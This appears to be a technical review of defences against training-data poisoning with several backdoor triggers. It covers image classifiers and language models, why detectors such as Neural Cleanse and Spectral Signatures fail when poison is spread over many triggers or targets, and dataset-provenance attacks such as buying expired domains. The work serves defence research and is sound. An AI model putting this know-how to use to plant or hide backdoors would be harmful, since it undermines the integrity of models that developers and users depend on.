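# Defending against training-data poisoning that uses several backdoor triggers

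## Multi-trigger poisoning and how a defence is judged

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. This hidden behaviour is the backdoor. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes this attack from availability poisoning, which makes a model worse on everything and which developers can usually detect by monitoring ordinary performance figures. A backdoor barely changes those figures because the developer's test set does not contain the trigger.

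The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They trained a detector for US road signs on data that included pictures of stop signs with a Post-it-sized sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector then classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, whether the sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

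Text can be poisoned in the same way. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some of the training reviews praised the film and contained the name "James Bond", but were labelled "negative". One of the resulting models classified about 89% of test inputs containing that name as negative, as the attacker intended. Because the trigger is an ordinary name in an ordinary sentence, only the wrong label could alert a person skimming the data.

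Both examples have one trigger, and for years most research on defences assumed that attacks used only one. But an attacker can use several. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* that more than one attacker can poison a dataset scraped from the web.

### The measurements

The target label is the output that the attacker wants, which is "speed limit" for the road signs and "negative" for the reviews. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, or $M/N$ for $M$ altered examples out of $N$. With several triggers, the rate can mean the total share or the share for each trigger, and confusing the two causes a tenfold error when there are ten triggers.

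A poisoning rate can also mislead because it doesn't show how many documents were poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred such documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents an outsider could insert is therefore probably a better measure of risk than whether they could control a given share of the data, such as 0.1%.

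Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. It is usually an average, so it can hide a large drop in a single class. In the road-sign experiment, the bomb sticker lowered average clean accuracy from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output. For a model $f$, a function $T$ that adds the trigger, and a target label $y_t$, it is

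$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y_t\big].$$

Alex and colleagues add the trigger to every test image except those that already belong to the target class. If those images were included, a clean model would show an attack success rate of about 10% on a test set with ten equally sized classes, because it would correctly label the images in the target class.

Even with that correction, the baseline success rate is not zero. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also tested the phrase "Tom Jerry", which they had never used as a trigger, and their models still produced the attacker's label on 18% to 22% of those inputs. These are ordinary errors, and a success rate of 89% should be compared with that baseline. The trigger may also reduce accuracy by itself. When Gu and colleagues tested a detector with no backdoor on images containing the yellow square, its average accuracy dropped from 90% to 82%.

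A good defence lowers the attack success rate to roughly that of an unpoisoned model and keeps clean accuracy close to its original level. Neither measure is enough alone. One defence that Alex and colleagues tried got rid of the backdoor but discarded so much data that the retrained model did no better than chance on clean images. For defences that flag suspicious items instead of repairing a model, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also ask for the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the added delay.

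### Several triggers in one dataset

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, define multi-trigger poisoning formally. Take a clean training set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ examples and $m$ triggers. For each trigger $k$, an attacker picks a subset of examples, adds the trigger and changes the labels, which yields a poisoned subset $\mathcal{D}_b^k$. The poisoned data as a whole is the union of these subsets, and the model trains on that union together with the untouched remainder $\mathcal{D}_c$:

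$$\hat{\mathcal{D}} = \mathcal{D}_c \cup \mathcal{D}_b^1 \cup \mathcal{D}_b^2 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{D}_b^m.$$

Because the subsets do not overlap, the total poisoning rate is the sum of the rates for the individual triggers:

$$\alpha = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_b^k|}{N}.$$

It makes no difference to the definition whether $m$ attackers did this or one attacker did it $m$ times.

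In parallel poisoning, all the subsets enter the dataset together and the model trains once on the mixture. Each poisoned example carries one trigger.

In sequential poisoning, the attackers again use separate subsets but act in turn. The first attacker poisons a subset, and a model trains on the result. The next attacker poisons a different, still clean subset, and training continues from the model's existing weights. Li and colleagues chose this arrangement to imitate someone downloading an already poisoned model and fine-tuning it. Later triggers tend to overwrite earlier ones.

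Hybrid poisoning layers several triggers in the same example, all with a single target label. There is only one poisoned subset, so the number of poisoned examples is no longer a sum over triggers, and adding a fifth trigger need not add any poisoned images. A model trained this way may also respond to some of the component triggers alone, though less reliably.

The attackers also have to choose labels, and there are three usual schemes.

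- All-to-one: every poisoned example gets the same target label, whichever trigger it carries.
- All-to-all: every poisoned example gets the label of the next class, so that $y$ becomes $(y+1) \bmod K$ when there are $K$ classes. Gu and colleagues had used the same rule on handwritten digits, where a triggered 3 becomes a 4.
- All-to-random: the target is a random class.

The random scheme is ambiguous, but it most likely assigns one random target label to each trigger. If every image drew its own random label, a model would have no pattern to learn and could hardly beat chance, yet several triggers in the experiments below succeed more than 99% of the time under this scheme. Two of the triggers, a checkerboard patch and an adversarially altered version of the same patch, are nearly identical, and at the highest poisoning rate they succeed 52% and 42% of the time. That is about what one would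 expect if they had different target labels.

For a defender, the schemes differ in how the poison is distributed across classes. Suppose an attacker poisons 5,000 images, drawn evenly from a set of 50,000 in ten equal classes. Under all-to-one, the poisoned images all get the same label and make up roughly half of the examples with that label. Under all-to-all, about one-tenth of every class is poisoned, so no class stands out.

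### Whether the triggers get in each other's way

Li and colleagues tested whether ten backdoors in one model would interfere with each other. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ten triggers from earlier work. Some of these triggers change a pixel or a small patch, some lay a faint pattern over the whole picture, and some vary from image to image. The researchers poisoned the set in parallel and trained two kinds of convolutional network (ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2) and two kinds of vision transformer (ViT-Small and ViT-Base) on it.

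At a total poisoning rate of 10%, the attackers alter 5,000 images, or 500 per trigger. At 0.2%, they alter 100 images, or ten per trigger. The table gives mean attack success over the ten triggers and four networks.

| Total rate | Images per trigger | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
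| 0.2% | 10 | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

The triggers coexist when each has 500 images. Average clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 96.2% in every row and under every scheme, so a developer could not use it to tell the mildest attack from the heaviest. Under all-to-all, attack success depends somewhat on the kind of network. At the 10% rate, mean success was about 78% on ResNet-18 and about 94% on each of the transformers.

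The more direct test of interference compares ten triggers used together with each trigger used alone. On ResNet-18 in the all-to-one setting, attack success averaged 97.95% for the ten together and 97.96% for the ten used singly. Clean accuracy was 92.88% for the combined attack and averaged 93.11% for the single ones. Each single trigger appeared in 5,000 images, 10% of the dataset, while each combined trigger appeared in 500. The combined triggers were therefore about as effective with a tenth as many examples each, which makes the attack a more serious threat than the matching averages alone suggest.

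Both averages are so close to 100% that the comparison would not reveal mild competition between triggers. Such competition might show at the lower rates, but there are no single-trigger runs at those rates to compare with, so the fall down each column of the table could come from interference or just from having fewer images. Li and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to differences in strength between triggers, which seems plausible for all-to-one, given how much the triggers' final results differ.

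At ten images per trigger in the all-to-one setting, the Dynamic trigger, which a trained generator creates separately for each image, still succeeded 90.28% of the time. A pattern blended over the whole image succeeded 52% of the time, the checkerboard patch 43%, and the weakest trigger less than 2%. Few of the triggers had a success rate near the mean of 33.25%. A mean would also be a poor summary of a defence, since an attacker who planted ten triggers needs only one to keep working. Tests of a defence against several triggers should therefore report the success rate for each one and focus on the highest.

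All-to-all attacks are harder than all-to-one attacks when there is little poisoned data. In an all-to-one attack, the model can learn to output the target class whenever the trigger is present and ignore the rest of the image. In an all-to-all attack, it must also recognise the true class, then output the next one. Ten images per trigger provide only about one example for each of the ten classes, and no trigger reached 10% success in this setting.

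The results hold on larger images, with exceptions. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, four of the five triggers averaged 85% or more under all-to-one at a 10% rate, but a patch called Trojan reached only 31%. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also put three trigger phrases into one language model, and each stayed within about two points of its success rate as the only trigger. Alex and colleagues found that several image attacks could succeed in the same model. Putting several triggers in one model therefore seems unlikely to weaken the attack, at least when each trigger has a few hundred examples.

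### What the defender holds

The defences a defender can use depend on what they have access to. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, sorts defences by the stage at which they act, and these stages correspond fairly well to four positions a defender can be in.

A defender who holds the training data can audit it before training the real model, by checking where examples came from and removing those that differ from the rest of their class. Many of these audits compare the activations that examples produce inside a neural network, so the defender often has to train a throwaway model on the suspect data first. NIST notes that such cleaning works better when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data. Using several triggers makes cleaning harder because each trigger accounts for only part of the poison.

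A defender who controls the training run can do more, such as following the loss on each example from epoch to epoch, holding back examples that the model learns in an unusual way, or training the model to unlearn them. The defender can also split the data into disjoint parts, train a model on each and have the models vote, which can give a provable limit on the effect of a given number of poisoned examples. Alex and colleagues describe a developer in this position, with trustworthy code of its own, an outside dataset too large to check by hand, and 250 examples known to be clean. Defences commonly assume a trusted clean set of this kind, and the effort of obtaining one is easy to overlook.

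Someone who downloads a finished model has no access to its training data or training run. They can only scan the model, for instance by trying to reconstruct a trigger that would produce a given label, and repair it by pruning suspicious neurons or fine-tuning on clean examples. Li and colleagues tested repair methods using 500 clean images, equal to 1% of CIFAR-10. A victim of sequential poisoning is partly in the same position, because auditing their own fine-tuning data will not reveal the examples that an earlier attacker used on the model they downloaded.

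A defender who sees only inputs and outputs, such as a customer using a model over the internet, is in the weakest position. This defender can place a filter between the user and the model that alters each input in various ways and checks whether the answer changes as it normally would. The filter can then reject a suspicious input or, with some methods, clean it before the model answers. The defender cannot repair the model or use input filters that need access to its internal activations.

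A developer who gathers data, trains on it and deploys the result can use all of these defences in turn, while the customer can use only the last kind. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% dealt with finished models and 33% with the training run, while defences applied before training were rare. They regard this imbalance as a mistake because it concentrates effort on the stage where the attack has already succeeded. They also found that more than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and that only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet benchmark.

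## Why the search for a single shortcut fails

A trigger that works on every input gives a model an unusually easy route to one label, which researchers call a shortcut. In the road-sign example, a sticker was enough to make the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, whereas fooling a clean model in the same way would normally take a much larger change to the picture. Many defences for finished models search for this shortcut. The best known is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). Researchers still use it as a baseline, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), and other detectors that compare classes with each other share its main weakness.

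### The assumption and the test

Write $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ for the size of the smallest change that makes the model output label $t$ whatever input receives it. If an attacker has planted a trigger $T_t$ for that label, Wang and colleagues expect

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds almost by definition. The trigger is itself a change that sends every input to $t$, so the smallest such change can't be larger. The right-hand inequality is the shortcut assumption, which is stronger than it looks. It requires that the trigger be small and work on inputs from every class, and that no other class have a comparable trigger. Taken literally, this inequality fails as soon as an attacker targets a second class, because the minimum on the right then includes another small number.

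In practice the method relies on a weaker assumption, that most labels have no backdoor. Wang and colleagues argued that an attacker would be unlikely to risk detection by putting many backdoors into one model. That argument now looks weak, because extra backdoors can make discovery by this particular detector less likely, and attackers who don't know about each other can't coordinate to keep the total low.

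The defender needs only the finished model and some correctly labelled clean images. For each class $t$, the defender searches for a pattern $\Delta$, which is a full-size image, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask sets how much of the pattern replaces the original pixel:

$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. The search then minimises, over the clean images $x$,

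$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the altered images the label $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises a change that covers much of the picture. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the resulting change made the model label more than 99% of the clean images as $y_t$.

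After repeating this for every class, the defender has one mask size per class and tests whether any is abnormally small. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A class with mask size $x$ gets the anomaly index

$$\frac{|x-\text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large masks because they belong to classes that are hard to reach.

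This worked well with one attacked class. Wang and colleagues tried it on six backdoored models for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. On the traffic signs, the search recovered a mask of size 14.71 in the right place for a trigger of size 16. It also flagged 23 clean labels in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, though the threshold alone could explain that many. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels, or 29, would fall that far below the median.

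### One attacked class, then seven

The following mask sizes are invented. Suppose a model has ten classes, an attacker has targeted one of them, and the search produces

12, 46, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53, 55, 57.

The median is 50.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 38.5, so the MAD is 2.5. The attacked class, with its mask of 12, has an index of $38.5/(1.4826\times 2.5)$, or about 10.4. No other class has an index above 1.8, so the defender learns that the model has a backdoor and which class it targets.

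Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers have targeted seven of the ten classes:

10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 50, 52, 54.

The median is now 14.5, a typical size for an attacked class, and the MAD is 3. The smallest mask gets an index of $4.5/(1.4826\times 3)$, about 1.0, so Neural Cleanse flags none of the seven attacked classes. The three clean classes have indices between 8.0 and 8.9, but the method ignores outliers on the large side. A person reading the list would notice the gap between 16 and 50 at once, but the method misses it because it compares each mask with the median.

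When mask sizes are grouped this tightly, the test fails only once attackers target half of the classes. If four of ten classes were attacked and the mask sizes were 10, 11, 12, 13, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 55, the smallest mask would still have an index of 5.9. If a fifth attacked class with a mask size of 14 replaced the class at 49, the index would drop to 0.7.

Real models reach the limit earlier. Wang and colleagues planted a separate trigger for each of several labels and found that detection became very difficult beyond 8 of 43 traffic-sign labels, or 19%. The limit was 3 of 10 labels for digits, and 29% and 37% of the labels for two face-recognition models. This is probably because clean masks vary much more in practice than in the invented lists, so an attacked class starts with a lower index. Each further attacked class lowers the median and widens the spread. As a rough calculation,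 if clean sizes are normally distributed, a class that scores 3 when it is the only target scores about 2.0 when 8 of 43 classes have equally small masks. That score is at the threshold, and the traffic-sign test failed at about the same number of attacked classes.

The search itself still worked in these experiments. Every attacked traffic-sign label had a smaller mask than the clean ones, and the recovered patterns looked like the real triggers. When all 43 labels had backdoors, Wang and colleagues skipped the outlier test and retrained the model to ignore every recovered pattern, which reduced average attack success to 2.83%. A defender who suspects many targets could do the same, but might also repair classes that are clean.

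An outlier test also needs enough classes to define what is normal. Qiu, Ma and colleagues proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) that with two classes the index is always 0.67. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both sizes' distances from it equal the MAD and the index reduces to 1/1.4826. The film-review classifiers described earlier had two labels, so this test could never flag them, even with a single trigger.

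### What happens on models with many triggers

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li and colleagues ran the mask search on a ResNet-18 network carrying all ten of their triggers at a total poisoning rate of 10%. Under all-to-all and all-to-random labelling, the mask sizes varied irregularly from class to class and could not be used to identify the target labels. They argue that every label now has a backdoor, so the statistical gap between attacked and normal labels disappears. This explanation is probably correct but incomplete, because the method seems to fail for different reasons under the two labelling schemes.

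In an all-to-all attack, triggers shift each class to the next, so none of them sends every input to a single class, which is the kind of shortcut the search is designed to find. Wang and colleagues proposed running a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. On CIFAR-10, an all-to-all attack would leave shortcuts in only 10 of the 90 possible pairs, which in theory is few enough for an outlier test to detect. But Wang and colleagues tested this variant on only one backdoored pair of digits, and it multiplies the computation by up to the number of classes.

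All-to-random is closer to the seven-class example. If each of ten triggers has its own randomly drawn target class, the triggers will cover between six and seven of the ten classes on average. The triggers also differ greatly in size, which would make the masks of the attacked classes uneven.

To measure how this affects the final model, Alex and colleagues turned Neural Cleanse into a data filter. They found a trigger, identified the neurons it activates, removed the training images that strongly activate those neurons, and retrained the model. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks, on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) with six, and on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) with five. The table gives mean attack success without and with the defence.

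| Dataset | One attack per model | All attacks in one model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.20% → 55.58% | 81.12% → 81.12% |
| GTSRB | 74.41% → 9.72% | 89.24% → 89.24% |
| Imagenette | 74.04% → 65.87% | 72.81% → 50.57% |

With all attacks present on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each trigger's success rate and the clean accuracy matched the undefended results to the last digit, so the filter had apparently flagged nothing. On Imagenette, about four-fifths of the drop in the mean success rate came from one trigger, a pattern hidden in the image's frequencies, whose success rate fell from 91.18% to 1.84%. A faint dimple pattern still succeeded 97.99% of the time, so an attacker would have kept a working backdoor.

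Alex and colleagues attribute the failure to the shifted median, which fits the CIFAR-10 results. They drew each attack's target at random, and seven draws from ten classes cover about five classes on average, enough to break the test even with idealized numbers. The explanation fits GTSRB poorly, because six attacks can target at most 6 of the 43 classes, fewer than the 8 that Wang and colleagues could still detect on traffic signs. Yet Neural Cleanse stopped none of the six attacks when they were combined, though it had cut four of them to success rates below 1% when each was alone.

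Network depth could partly explain why Neural Cleanse failed. Qiu and colleagues planted one small patch trigger in four large networks, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of the eight cases. Alex and colleagues used a 50-layer network, far deeper than the traffic-sign model in the 2019 tests. But on GTSRB, Neural Cleanse handled most of the single attacks with that same architecture, so depth alone can't explain why it failed there when the attacks were combined, and the cause is still unknown.

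Multi-trigger poisoning also doesn't explain every failure in the table. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse left five of the seven attacks largely intact even when each was used alone. One of them, a four-pixel checkerboard patch, still succeeded 91.91% of the time, although the method was designed to find that kind of trigger.

### More triggers, more targets, different triggers

An attacker can add triggers, add target labels, or use triggers that differ in form or in how fast the model learns them. These three changes matter to a defender for different reasons, but discussions of multi-trigger attacks often treat them as one.

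When several triggers share one target class, only that class is abnormal. The smallest change that makes the model predict this class is no larger than the smallest trigger, so in principle extra triggers make the class stand out more. However, finding one trigger is no longer enough to repair the model. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, that all had the same target. One round of detection and repair dealt with only one square, and it took three rounds to bring the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

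Detectors can also find the target class when the triggers are of very different kinds. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), two newer detectors reached 90% and 98% accuracy on models with ten different triggers and one target. Li and colleagues also found that detectors did well under all-to-one labelling and badly under the other two schemes. The number of targets therefore matters more than the number of triggers for a detector that compares classes.

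However, trigger reconstruction can struggle when several triggers share one target, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a large research programme on backdoor detection. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an "N-to-One" attack that gave a CIFAR-10 model a maximum index of 0.81, lower than the 1.32 of a clean model. Its triggers were also designed to be imperceptible, so their number may not explain the low index. Recovering a trigger also doesn't reveal every input that can activate a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that other perturbations could still activate a backdoor after a defence had reduced the original trigger to chance level.

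Detectors that look for outlying classes assume that most classes are clean, and adding targets breaks that assumption. When the same imperceptible attack used three triggers to target labels 0, 1 and 2 on a larger image set, Neural Cleanse flagged labels 0, 2 and 7. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), another detector of this kind fell to a score of 0.14, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, when all ten CIFAR-10 classes were attacked. A method that compares whole models scored 1.00 on the same task.

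One remedy is to judge each class without comparing it to the others. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) proposes a statistic with one fixed threshold and applies it both to models with only two classes and to models with several attacks.

Changing the trigger's form affects the search before any classes are compared. Neural Cleanse (2019) can only represent a trigger as a fixed pattern behind a mask, and it penalizes large masks. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that such searches miss triggers like a change of artistic style, which have no fixed pattern in the pixels. Neural Cleanse can also miss large triggers. In tests with white squares on 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, it failed to identify the attacked class once the square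 grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels.

Faint patterns over the whole picture are an in-between case. On CIFAR-10, Alex and colleagues blended in random noise at a strength of 0.075, which over 1,024 pixels amounts to a mask of size 77. Their dimple pattern, at a strength of 0.025, had a mask size of about 26. When each was the only attack, Neural Cleanse missed the noise and removed the dimples, as one would expect from the mask sizes. But it also missed the checkerboard patch, whose mask size is only 4, so size alone can't explain which triggers it misses.

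Some triggers work only on inputs from certain source classes, which breaks the assumption that a shortcut exists from every class. Object detectors pose a more basic problem because they produce many outputs for each image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that Neural Cleanse and several later defences implicitly assume a single label.

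How fast a model learns a trigger affects defences that monitor training, but not Neural Cleanse, which examines only the finished model. Anti-Backdoor Learning monitors training and treats examples with an unusually low loss early on as poisoned. However, Alex and colleagues found that models learn some triggers faster than clean images and others more slowly. On CIFAR-10, examples carrying one optimised trigger had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss after that. When several triggers are present, examples carrying the one the model learns fastest can also fill the list of suspects, leaving no room for examples with the other triggers.

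### The signals that other defences use

Defenders can look for signs of a backdoor other than a single abnormal class, but each method relies on its own assumption. Some methods cluster a class's examples by their activations inside the network, on the assumption that poisoned examples will form a separate group. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) explains that source-specific triggers undermine this assumption because the activations of images that carry them need not differ much from those of clean images. Li and colleagues plotted the activations of their poisoned images and found no meaningful clusters under all-to-all labelling.

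Methods that examine individual neurons rely on the assumption that a few of them carry the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues tested one such scanner, ABS, which missed an ordinary backdoor that had a nearly 100% attack success rate when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the data. They concluded that the assumption rarely holds.

*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes an input filter that alters regions of an image and checks whether the model's answer changes. Against two triggers on CIFAR-10, the filter reduced attack success from 91.56% to 3.45%. But the paper warns that the filter can miss a weak trigger when the image also contains a dominant one, because the dominant trigger keeps the answer the same when the filter alters the weak one.

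| Signal | What the defender measures | What would erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Whether one label is unusually easy to reach | Backdoors to many labels, or triggers that work only on some source classes |
| Cluster | Whether the examples in a class split into a clean and a poisoned group | Several triggers in one class, all-to-all labels, or poisoned examples with activations like those of clean ones |
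| Learning speed | Whether the loss on some examples follows an unusual course | Poisoned examples that the model learns at the same pace as clean ones |
| Internal activity | Whether a few neurons account for the backdoor | A backdoor spread over many neurons |
| Input sensitivity | Whether the answer changes normally when part of the input changes | A second trigger in the same input that keeps the answer fixed |

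## Auditing the dataset before training

An audit is meant to remove poisoned examples before the real model trains on them. The checks that take the least work come first, and they cover only where an example came from and whether it has changed since someone last looked at it. Later checks either train a throwaway model on the suspect data and search its activations for odd examples, or use a language model to read the examples one at a time.

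### Where the data came from

Maintainers often publish a large web dataset as a list of links with captions and leave each user to download the images, which may have changed since the maintainer indexed them. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what its old links return. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

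The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash beside each link, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the check. They also supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. A defender who uses a dataset of this kind should therefore first check whether it comes with hashes and whether the download tool compares them. Without hashes, the defender can at least drop links whose domains have changed owners since the maintainer indexed them.

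A hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as an image that a website has resized or re-encoded. This loss may be acceptable, because much of what changes is useless anyway. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, could download only 2.3 million of the roughly three million captioned web images in CC3M. Some of those were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", paired with the original captions.

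Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit need a different check. Wikipedia's moderators revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but in 2023 the official snapshot visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the malicious text would stay in the snapshot even after moderators removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues recommended visiting the articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to revert the bad ones.

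A defender can also limit how many examples any one source contributes. If an attacker needs 250 documents, as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, a cap of 50 documents per domain would force them to control five domains instead of one. This makes the attack more expensive but still possible, since expired domains are cheap. A defender also would not want to limit a source like Wikipedia to 50 articles.

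These checks don't rely on assumptions about the trigger, so they work as well against ten triggers as against one. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the maintainer indexed. If the file was poisoned before it was indexed, or the poison came from a contractor the defender trusts, the records will show no problem.

### Two clusters, or one direction

To find poison from accepted sources, the defender has to examine the data itself. Two methods from 2018 still serve as baselines. Both assume that a network assigns the target label to clean images because of their content and to poisoned images because of the trigger, so the two groups should produce different activations inside the network even though they have the same label.

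Activation Clustering, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, takes one class at a time. For each example $i$ with that label, the defender records the vector $h_i$ of activations in the network's last hidden layer. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the vectors into two groups $C_1$ and $C_2$, with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in C_1}\lVert h_i-\mu_1\rVert^2+\sum_{i\in C_2}\lVert h_i-\mu_2\rVert^2.$$

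Any class can be cut in two this way, so the defender needs to know whether the cut is a natural one. The silhouette score of an example compares its average distance $a_i$ to its own group with its average distance $b_i$ to the other group:

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

If the average score is close to 1, the groups are well separated, and the defender removes the smaller one. An average near 0 suggests that the class does not split into distinct groups.

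Spectral Signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, searches for a direction instead of a group. The defender subtracts the class average $\bar h$ from every vector and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix they form). Each example then gets the score

$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the defender removes the examples with the highest scores. If the trigger is the largest source of variation in the class, $v$ points towards the poisoned examples and they score highest.

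Several triggers in one class can defeat both methods. Two triggers produce three groups, one clean and two poisoned, but k-means sorts them into only two clusters. It may put one trigger's examples in the small cluster and leave the other's among the clean images. The silhouette score is also likely to fall, so the defender may conclude that the class is clean.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difficulty for Spectral Signatures. Suppose clean images in a class have a variance of 1 along the direction in which they differ most, and almost none along the triggers' directions. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class has a trigger that moves the activations by a distance $D$, the trigger adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ along its direction. With 10% of the class poisoned and $D=5$, that is 2.25, so $v$ points along the trigger's direction. If the attacker divides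 the same poison equally among five triggers that move the activations at right angles to each other, each trigger has 2% of the class and adds only about 0.5. Then $v$ follows the ordinary differences between clean images, and the defender removes unusual clean images instead of poisoned ones. If one trigger is much stronger than the rest, $v$ points along that trigger's direction, and examples with the other triggers score close to zero.

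All-to-all labelling spreads the poisoned samples even more thinly across classes. With ten triggers and a total poisoning rate of 10%, each trigger appears in only about 1% of the samples in any class.

### How the two methods did against several attacks

Alex and colleagues ran both methods on the attacks described earlier, removed the suspect images and retrained. They always removed 15% of the data when using Spectral Signatures. The table gives mean attack success in percent.

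| Dataset | Attacks | No defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One at a time | 79.20 | 66.25 | 21.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | All together | 81.12 | 83.23 | 46.36 |
| GTSRB | One at a time | 74.41 | 59.50 | 50.87 |
| GTSRB | All together | 89.24 | 88.84 | 80.79 |
| Imagenette | One at a time | 74.04 | 46.92 | 44.01 |
| Imagenette | All together | 72.81 | 52.10 | 30.62 |

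On CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering worked no better than having no defense when the dataset contained all seven attacks. When each attack was used alone, it reliably stopped only the frequency pattern, whose success rate fell to 0.63%. In the combined dataset, that pattern succeeded 99.79% of the time. This increase accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in the mean attack success rate from the single-attack datasets to the combined one.

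Spectral Signatures started with a much lower average attack success rate, which rose from 21.69% to 46.36%. This rise was also concentrated, with two triggers accounting for over 90% of it. The faint dimple pattern's success rate went from 1.87% to 99.80%, and that of the optimised Narcissus trigger, which the attackers had put in only 25 images, went from 33.89% to 94.66%. The random-noise pattern and the single pixel stayed below 4%. The checkerboard patch succeeded about 90% of the time in both settings, so multi-trigger poisoning did not cause the defence's failure against it.

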